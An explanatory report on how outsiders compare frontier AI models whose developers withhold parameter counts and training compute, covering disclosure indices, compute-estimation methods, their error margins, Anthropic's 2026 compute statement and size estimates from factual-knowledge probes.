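# Comparing frontier AI models across developers when their scale is undisclosed

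## What a comparison needs and what developers keep secret

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They are large neural networks that write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Regulators need to compare these models to decide which ones to supervise, and forecasters need to do so to judge how fast the field is moving. The developers of the leading models publish test results and prices, but most of them don't publish a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for quantities they cannot observe directly.

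### The basic quantities

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size is the number of parameters. Models take in and produce text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first training stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. Developers usually add a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model attempts problems or longer tasks and the software rewards good answers and completed tasks. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer. It is separate from training compute, although a developer can often improve answers by increasing either.

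Both kinds of compute have the same unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Training compute is a total.) For an ordinary language model the pretraining total follows from size and data. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide to a research group's public database of AI models, accordingly gives the rule

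training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where text that the developer uses twice counts twice. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, so their size can be counted in two ways. Such a model contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used to process a given token are called active parameters. The formula uses their number, not the total, which can be many times larger.

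### Three questions that people run together

"Which model is ahead?" can mean which model is more capable, which took more resources to train, or which falls under a rule. These questions can have different answers, as two invented models show.

The older model is the one just described, with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining. The newer one is a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active. Its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth as much. Thanks to better data and a long reinforcement learning stage, it beats the older model on nearly every test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes systems trained with more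 than 10²⁵ FLOP. The newer model is more capable and has more total parameters, but only the older one exceeds this threshold on pretraining compute alone. The newer model also exceeds it if its reinforcement learning took more than 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that stage counts.

People understandably conflate scale with capability, because developers who spent more on training have tended to get better models. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. But the link is much weaker between developers than within one developer's family of models, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained from a given amount of compute, differs between companies and improves over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) classes operations, parameters and data as inputs, which do not amount to capability by themselves.

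### What developers publish and what they withhold

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, 175 billion. In March 2023 it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. That October, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University gave OpenAI as an example of the industry becoming less transparent. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. The United Nations University notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, presumably in part because the companies with the largest models stopped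 reporting them, while outside estimates of training compute kept rising.

The most systematic record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each covering one piece of information about the company's flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025.

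| Developer and model | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 11% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 75% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 100% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 26% | 38% |

The compute score has nine indicators, including the compute, hardware, duration and energy use of the final training run. Google's 11% is one indicator of the nine, earned by disclosing that it trains on its own machines. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, state how much compute the final run took. Model information has four indicators: basic properties such as size and architecture, a detailed account of the architecture, the models from which the flagship derives, and the compute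 it needs to perform a specified task. Anthropic has one of the four, and the totals for each indicator imply that it is the one on derivation, so the flagship's size remains undisclosed. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers are most secretive about the models that took the most compute by outside estimates.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute even when its developer has a low compute score. Alibaba scored 11%, but Qwen 3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and count its parameters. Alibaba also published the amount of training data, which is the other number the formula above needs. This probably explains much of the split in Costa's audit of 62 systems, where all 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate and 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026, have none. Open weights do not amount to full disclosure,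 though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The compute score rose from 17% in October 2023 to 51% in May 2024, then fell to 26% in December 2025. Over the same editions, the average for the whole index went from 37 to 58 to 41 out of 100. Changes in method explain part of this. For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to file reports, and six companies released new information about compute usage as a result. For 2025, only seven of the 13 companies filed reports, the mix of companies changed, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The scores on size are even harder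 to compare. A group of indicators called "model basics" averaged 89% in 2024. The stricter group that replaced it in 2025 combines size, architecture and the types of input and output into a single all-or-nothing indicator.

Individual disclosures are stronger evidence than the averages that developers are revealing less. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 flagship. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta lost a point on the index because it replaced its chip count with a figure of 7.38 million chip-hours, though the new figure is arguably more useful for estimating compute, since a chip count without a duration gives no total.

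Competition is the reason companies give most plainly for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific, telling the index team that operation and parameter counts "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with facts about architecture and data, and that such details could expose security vulnerabilities through reverse engineering.

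The competitive worry has some basis, because under the six-times rule any two of compute, active parameters and training tokens determine the third. A developer that publishes compute and model size therefore also reveals how much text it trained on. A compute figure alone reveals much less, especially if it is rounded to the nearest power of ten. The security argument is less convincing as it stands, because Google does not explain how an attacker could use an operation count to find a vulnerability. Wan and colleagues think the wide spread of scores reflects developers' choices, since IBM and Writer answered every question on compute. Their inference is reasonable, but IBM's cost disclosure concerns a model with about 8 billion parameters, and a company in that position has less to lose from disclosure than one competing for the lead.

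So far, the law has made developers disclose more about data than about compute. California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's summaries must include statistics such as the number of data points, which might eventually help outsiders estimate token counts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it is extremely difficult to check such a summary using only the trained model.

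### Why published figures may not be comparable

Suppose that two developers do publish a number. It may still not be the same number.

A comparison of model sizes depends on whether it uses total or active parameters. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) groups models by active parameters because it considers totals misleading for mixture-of-experts designs. Its sample includes the Indian model Sarvam-105B, with 106 billion parameters in total and 10.3 billion active, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion on every token. Sarvam-105B therefore has about four times as many total parameters as the Qwen model but well under half as many active ones. The choice of count also changes estimates of training compute. Inkling, another model in the sample, has about 975 billion parameters, of which 41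 billion are active. If its developer had trained it on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the formula would give 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the active count and, wrongly, 1.2 × 10²⁶ from the total. Active counts are an incomplete measure too, because the compute a model needs to answer also depends on its attention mechanism, the length of the text and the implementation, as Agarwal and Jain point out.

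Developers also differ in what they count as training. IBM puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trial runs to choose settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. Writer reports $7–8 million, including about $6 million for compute and around $1.5 million for research and development. IBM spent more in total, but Writer spent three times as much on the final run if its compute figure is read as the cost of that run, as Wan and colleagues read it. The same problem affects counts of operations. Epoch AI includes pretraining in its main figure, along with the training of any pretrained model that the developer built on, and records fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model, in a separate column. A developer that included a large reinforcement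 learning stage in its own total would report a higher figure than a rival that left it out, even if the two had done identical work.

Equal FLOP counts can represent quite different amounts of chip time, because chips handle short, less precise numbers faster than long ones. Epoch AI does not correct for this. The number format also matters when estimating FLOP from chip time. For MedBERT, a small model that took one week on a single chip, nobody reported the precision or the chip settings, and Epoch AI estimates that the missing information alone could change the result by a factor of four. FLOP counts can also differ because some sources treat a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two.

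Distillation is perhaps the most awkward case, because another company may have done the missing computation. A developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher, and gets some of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the original effort. Varya, a video model from the Indian company Avataar AI, is a distilled version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2, so a compute figure for Varya alone would reveal little about the computation behind its abilities. The teacher's training should be included when estimating how much compute it takes to reach that level of ability from nothing, but not when estimating how much Avataar AI itself used. Outsiders often cannot choose whether to include it, because only seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed which models their flagship derives from.

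### Matching methods to questions

Comparing capability doesn't require any of these figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use test results to place models on one scale, even when two models share no tests, and without assuming how capability grows with compute. Comparing resources requires the developer's own numbers or an outside estimate of them. Answering the legal question requires a compute figure that covers the same stages as the rule. Even then, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the result to select models for further evaluations and risk assessments.

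| Question | Methods that can answer it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is more capable? | A capability index built from many benchmarks; direct tests; pretraining loss, where developers report it on the same text | Whether test conditions and inference compute match |
| Which took more resources to train? | Developers' figures; estimates from hardware, or from parameters and tokens; size estimates from a model's answers; prices, speed and spending as weaker evidence | Whether the figures cover the same stages and the same kind of parameters |
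| Which falls under a rule? | A compute estimate, with its range of error, set against the threshold | Which computation counts under that rule |

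## Estimating training compute from outside

When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the chips used, from the size of the model and its data, or from the model's test scores. Epoch AI uses all three methods. Its mid-2025 list of the largest models contains 33 that its researchers estimate were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and they could not confidently rule out that another 22 also reached that level.

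### Chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. It is well below one because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

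Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 35% utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers rarely publish all four numbers, so Epoch AI fills the gaps with assumptions. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 but not the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company would probably have used them by then, and looked up the V100's peak speed for that format, 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. It also assumed 30% utilization and estimated a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

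Utilization is often a modest source of error. At 30% the 100,000-chip example comes to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50% to 3.9 × 10²⁶. But Epoch AI's assumptions vary. In a separate analysis of research and training compute, it assumed 15–35% for pretraining and only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, where chips run less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers. If the developer in the example had spent the last 30 of its 90 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the total would fall to about 2.1 × 10²⁶.

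The chip count and the duration can be much further off. A company may announce a cluster of 100,000 chips and use half of it for a given model, or spend part of the 90 days on trial runs. Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of GPT-4's hardware and training time when it estimated the model's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Parameters and tokens

The other direct method is the six-times rule from the previous section, 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens comes to

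6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the same model has 2 trillion parameters in total and someone uses that number, the estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁶, ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make because developers and journalists usually quote total size.

When it has enough information, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method, because counting doesn't require guessing the hardware's utilization. Where the architecture is public, its researchers can add up the operations layer by layer. They calculate that running one token through the original 2017 transformer takes 3.1 × 10⁸ operations. Google trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Tripling the per-token figure to include the operations that adjust the model's weights gives a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

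The six-times rule would have given 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for that model, nearly 40% more. Most of the gap comes from the tables that convert words into numbers, which count as parameters but need almost no arithmetic. These tables are a tiny share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the rule is more accurate for frontier models. It underestimates compute when developers train on very long passages, because the attention layers in a standard design compare each token with the others in the passage, and the rule leaves out those comparisons.

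When enough information is reported to use both methods, comparing the estimates can reveal errors. The cluster in the hardware example would need only about 12 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If reports said that a developer had trained the 200-billion-parameter model on that cluster for 90 days, either one of the figures would be wrong or most of those days would have gone to something other than pretraining.

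Training compute is hard to estimate from model size and the number of training tokens for the leading closed models, because neither figure is public. Even with a good estimate of a model's size, outsiders still have to guess the number of tokens, and a twofold error in either figure produces a twofold error in the compute estimate. This method also covers only pretraining, so the reinforcement learning stage needs its own estimate.

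### Benchmark scores

When Epoch AI knows too little about a model's hardware, size or data, it can estimate the model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This method, called imputation, is possible because models with more training compute tend to score higher.

Researchers collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute they know. For each benchmark, they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, which flattens where models fail almost every question and where scores approach the maximum. To estimate a closed model's compute, they find its score on the curve and read off the corresponding compute. They repeat this for each benchmark the model has been tested on, and Epoch AI uses the median of the estimates. It also fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, on the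 reasonable assumption that closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were no less efficient.

To test the method, the researchers removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves, and compared the imputed figure with the true one. They also removed the Llama 3 family all at once.

| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
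| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Across all the data, the mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that needs only test scores, though Epoch AI calls the results fairly speculative. Five of the seven estimates in the table are too high. DeepSeek-V2 had the largest error, as expected if DeepSeek got more capability out of its compute than the other developers in the sample did.

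The test can only include models whose compute is known, and these are mostly open-weight, while the method is needed for closed models. A partial check is possible for one closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores imply 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two kinds of evidence at least agree on the order of magnitude.

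Compute estimates imputed from test scores shouldn't be used to study how scores depend on compute, since the scores were used to produce the estimates. Epoch AI labels these estimates in its database so that users can filter them out.

### How confident Epoch AI is in its figures

Epoch AI attaches a confidence grade to each database entry, and each grade stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Each grade covers an entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and is set by the least certain of the three.

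The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses slightly different labels, which presumably correspond to the same three grades. The main closed models on it are labeled as follows.

| Label | Closed models and estimates (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶; Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10²⁵; Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Developers' own statements about compute, hardware, size or data |
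| Low-precision | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵; Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵; GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10²⁵; GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵; Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Mostly imputation; hardware reports for GPT-4; remarks about cost for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Speculative | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶; Claude Sonnet 4, 5.0 × 10²⁵; no figure for GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comparison with earlier models and with the developer's resources |

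The grades are less precise than they appear. GPT-4 has the middle label on the list, but Epoch AI's methods guide uses it as the example of a speculative estimate. The intervals don't always match the reasoning either. A factor of 31 in each direction around the figure for Claude Opus 4 gives a range of 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI says in its notes on the model that Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

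The notes also give little evidence for that entry. Epoch AI starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it estimates took 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It suggests that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up successor, and reasons that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It adds that the scale might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. These inferences are reasonable, but they don't use hardware data, a token count or a benchmark curve for Opus 4 itself.

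### Why imputation fails for reasoning models

Figures for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are missing because Epoch AI does not impute training compute for these reasoning models. Developers trained them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their score comes from the inference compute they use during the test. A curve fitted to models that answer immediately would therefore overestimate their training compute.

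Reinforcement learning also raises scores with little extra training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into everything after it. Around September 2024 they found techniques that let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. A developer that once needed 100 units of compute for pretraining and one for later training could then get the same results with ten and one. Imputation would still give a figure near 100 units for the model that used 11. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

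Benchmark scores alone can be a misleading guide to training compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

### Why imputation runs high for newer models

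Imputation also gradually becomes less accurate as models improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. If the curves come from models a year older than the one in question, the imputed figure will be about six times too high on average. With a six-month gap it will be about 2.4 times too high, and with a two-year gap about 36 times.

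A model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would appear to have used 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP if its compute were estimated from 2024 curves. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google had released it later than the other models, so its true compute was probably lower than its scores would suggest.

One could divide the imputed figure by the expected gain, but the rate of gain is too uncertain for this to work well over long periods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of about 3.5 a year. Over two years, the correction would be 12 at their rate and 36 at the sixfold rate, a threefold difference. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing,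 since Mertens and colleagues separate shared progress from the advantages of particular developers.

### How much developers differ in efficiency

Those particular advantages are the main subject of the study by Mertens and colleagues, who wanted to know whether leading companies have a "secret sauce" that gives them better models for the same compute. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then modelled each score as the sum of several effects:

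log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and it turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The remainder is whatever is particular to one model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, so its models score as if they had about 60 times the compute of models from small developers, the baseline group. DeepSeek's multiple is 2.3.

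The largest gap, a factor of 61, is between Nvidia and the small developers. This factor may not hold for frontier models, because the researchers count high-quality datasets and teacher models as part of the "secret sauce," and such techniques are especially effective for small models.

Differences within companies are more worrying for imputation. After adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark the ratio was 186. With a spread of 41, an estimate based only on the developer, the release date and an MMLU-Pro score would be off by a factor of more than about six in one case out of five. Epoch AI does better by using many benchmarks and restricting the sample to efficient models.

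With a slope of 0.79, a rise from 60% to 65% on a test corresponds to about 1.9 times as much compute, but a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to about nine times as much. Near the top of a test, a small change in the test conditions or a few faulty questions can therefore change the estimate substantially. A benchmark is nearly useless for imputing compute once the leading models score above 90% on it.

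Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale matters far more than technique at the frontier. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the top models to compute, and find that growth in compute alone can explain the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in 2025. This result depends heavily on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. They use 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), apparently from LifeArchitect.ai, the only source they knew of for large closed models. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-sixtieth as large.

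The difference changes the conclusion substantially. The improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 was 2.5 on the log-odds scale. With the higher figure, compute contributes 2.9, more than the whole gain. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, it contributes about 1.5, or 60% of the gain. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and found that scale was still the main driver of frontier performance, but that check leaves out the large closed models in question. They also excluded reasoning models, so the study provides little evidence about the systems that have led the field since.

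### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Outsiders seldom learn how accurate their estimates of closed models' training compute were. Anthropic made a partial check possible on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models set new performance records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

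According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that the true figure was in many cases far below 10²⁶ FLOPs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports McCandlish's clarification that the limit covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining.

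Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. The company could benefit from a reputation for efficiency, but it also disclosed information it had kept secret for competitive reasons, and it used the disclosure to argue for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of its own models. Both facts make it less likely that Anthropic deliberately understated its compute.

However, the statement gives only an upper limit for most of the year's models, with no figure for any one of them. Smaller models also count as much as flagships towards "most". Anthropic's releases in 2026 included Mythos Preview, three versions of Fable, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, points out in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable could all have exceeded 10²⁶ without making the statement false, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the frontier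 models below that limit would be earlier versions of Opus. The statement also does not cover the three models that Anthropic had built by November but not released, two of which scored higher on its internal capability index than any Claude model on the market.

As with distillation, it is also unclear whether the total includes the compute used for a larger model that wrote training text for a smaller one, a case Epoch AI raised in 2025. If Anthropic trained some of its 2026 models on the output of larger ones and left the larger ones out of the total, the smaller models may have depended on considerably more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

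The statement led Nesov to revise an estimate of the compute used in the original training of the Opus 4 series. The earlier estimate was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based partly on the model size implied by the price. It assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ under the six-times rule. Nesov now guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵. These fairly modest changes cut the total by a factor of four, partly because a smaller model needs less text at any given number of tokens per parameter. Nesov had also assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, which older chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but now leans towards 16-bit.

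Anthropic's statement conflicts less with Epoch AI's published figures. Epoch AI's only estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP for a Claude model is 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, which dates from 2025, so a statement about 2026 releases doesn't directly refute it. The statement does make the estimate look somewhat high, because Anthropic had less need to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 if it could push the frontier with less a year later. However, GPT-5 is a precedent for a better model that took less compute than its predecessor. A true value below 10²⁶, such as 8 × 10²⁵, would still fall well within Epoch AI's stated range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI does not appear to have responded publicly.

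Kaplan's explanation for the low totals conflicts with the frontier findings of Mertens and colleagues. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Kaplan has the better evidence for 2026, since Anthropic knows its own totals and the study by Mertens and colleagues ends in March 2025, but that evidence comes from only one company.

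OpenAI and Google may have exceeded 10²⁶, unlike Anthropic. McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, while acknowledging that it cannot see their data. The results of Mertens and colleagues can't confirm or refute this belief. Their developer effects convert to an efficiency factor of about 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI, but the margins of error are very wide, and the study relied on outside estimates of compute for closed models. If those estimates were too high for Claude, as McCandlish suggests, the study would have understated Anthropic's efficiency.

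## Estimating model size from a model's answers

Outsiders can't apply the six-times rule to most closed models because they don't know how large the models are. One way to estimate a model's size is to ask it questions about obscure facts. Without web search, a model has to answer from the information stored in its parameters, and each parameter can store only a little. A model that answers many more of these questions correctly than another is therefore probably larger.

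Factual questions are better than reasoning problems for estimating a model's size. A small model can learn a general method for solving equations, but no general method gives the year a particular town in Maine was founded. *AA-Omniscience (2025)*, which introduced a benchmark of factual questions, reports a clear association between size and factual accuracy among open-weight models. Larger models were not consistently better at avoiding false answers, however, so the useful signal of size is factual accuracy, not reliability.

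The most ambitious attempt to estimate model size this way is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a test of 1,400 factual questions by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI. Li published it in April 2026 and has since revised it substantially. The figures below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

### Choosing the questions

Li sorted the questions by obscurity into seven tiers of 200, using six landmark models that range from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark answered them correctly and a larger one did not, which usually means that a question is ambiguous.

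A first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, a fifth-tier one for the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and a seventh-tier one for the body of water into which Russia's Bolshaya Khopa flows. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 ask about computer scientists. The questions about computer scientists ask for the person's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author, so a model that guesses a popular field gets at most half credit. Another AI model grades the answers. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores, with no deduction for wrong answers.

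### From a score to a size

In principle one could count the facts a model knows and divide by the storage capacity of a parameter. But published estimates of that capacity range from 1.4 to 3.6 bits, as the LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC note in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), their replication of Li's work. Li instead fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

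accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242.

A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the formula backwards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, so

log₁₀(parameters in billions) = (0.805 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 ≈ 3.54,

which gives about 3,500 billion, or 3.5 trillion, parameters. To find the margin of error, Li removed each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing size. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or about 1.1 to 11 trillion for Fable 5.

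| Closed model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
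| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 71.0% | 0.9 trillion | 0.3–2.8 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.2 trillion | 0.1–0.8 trillion |

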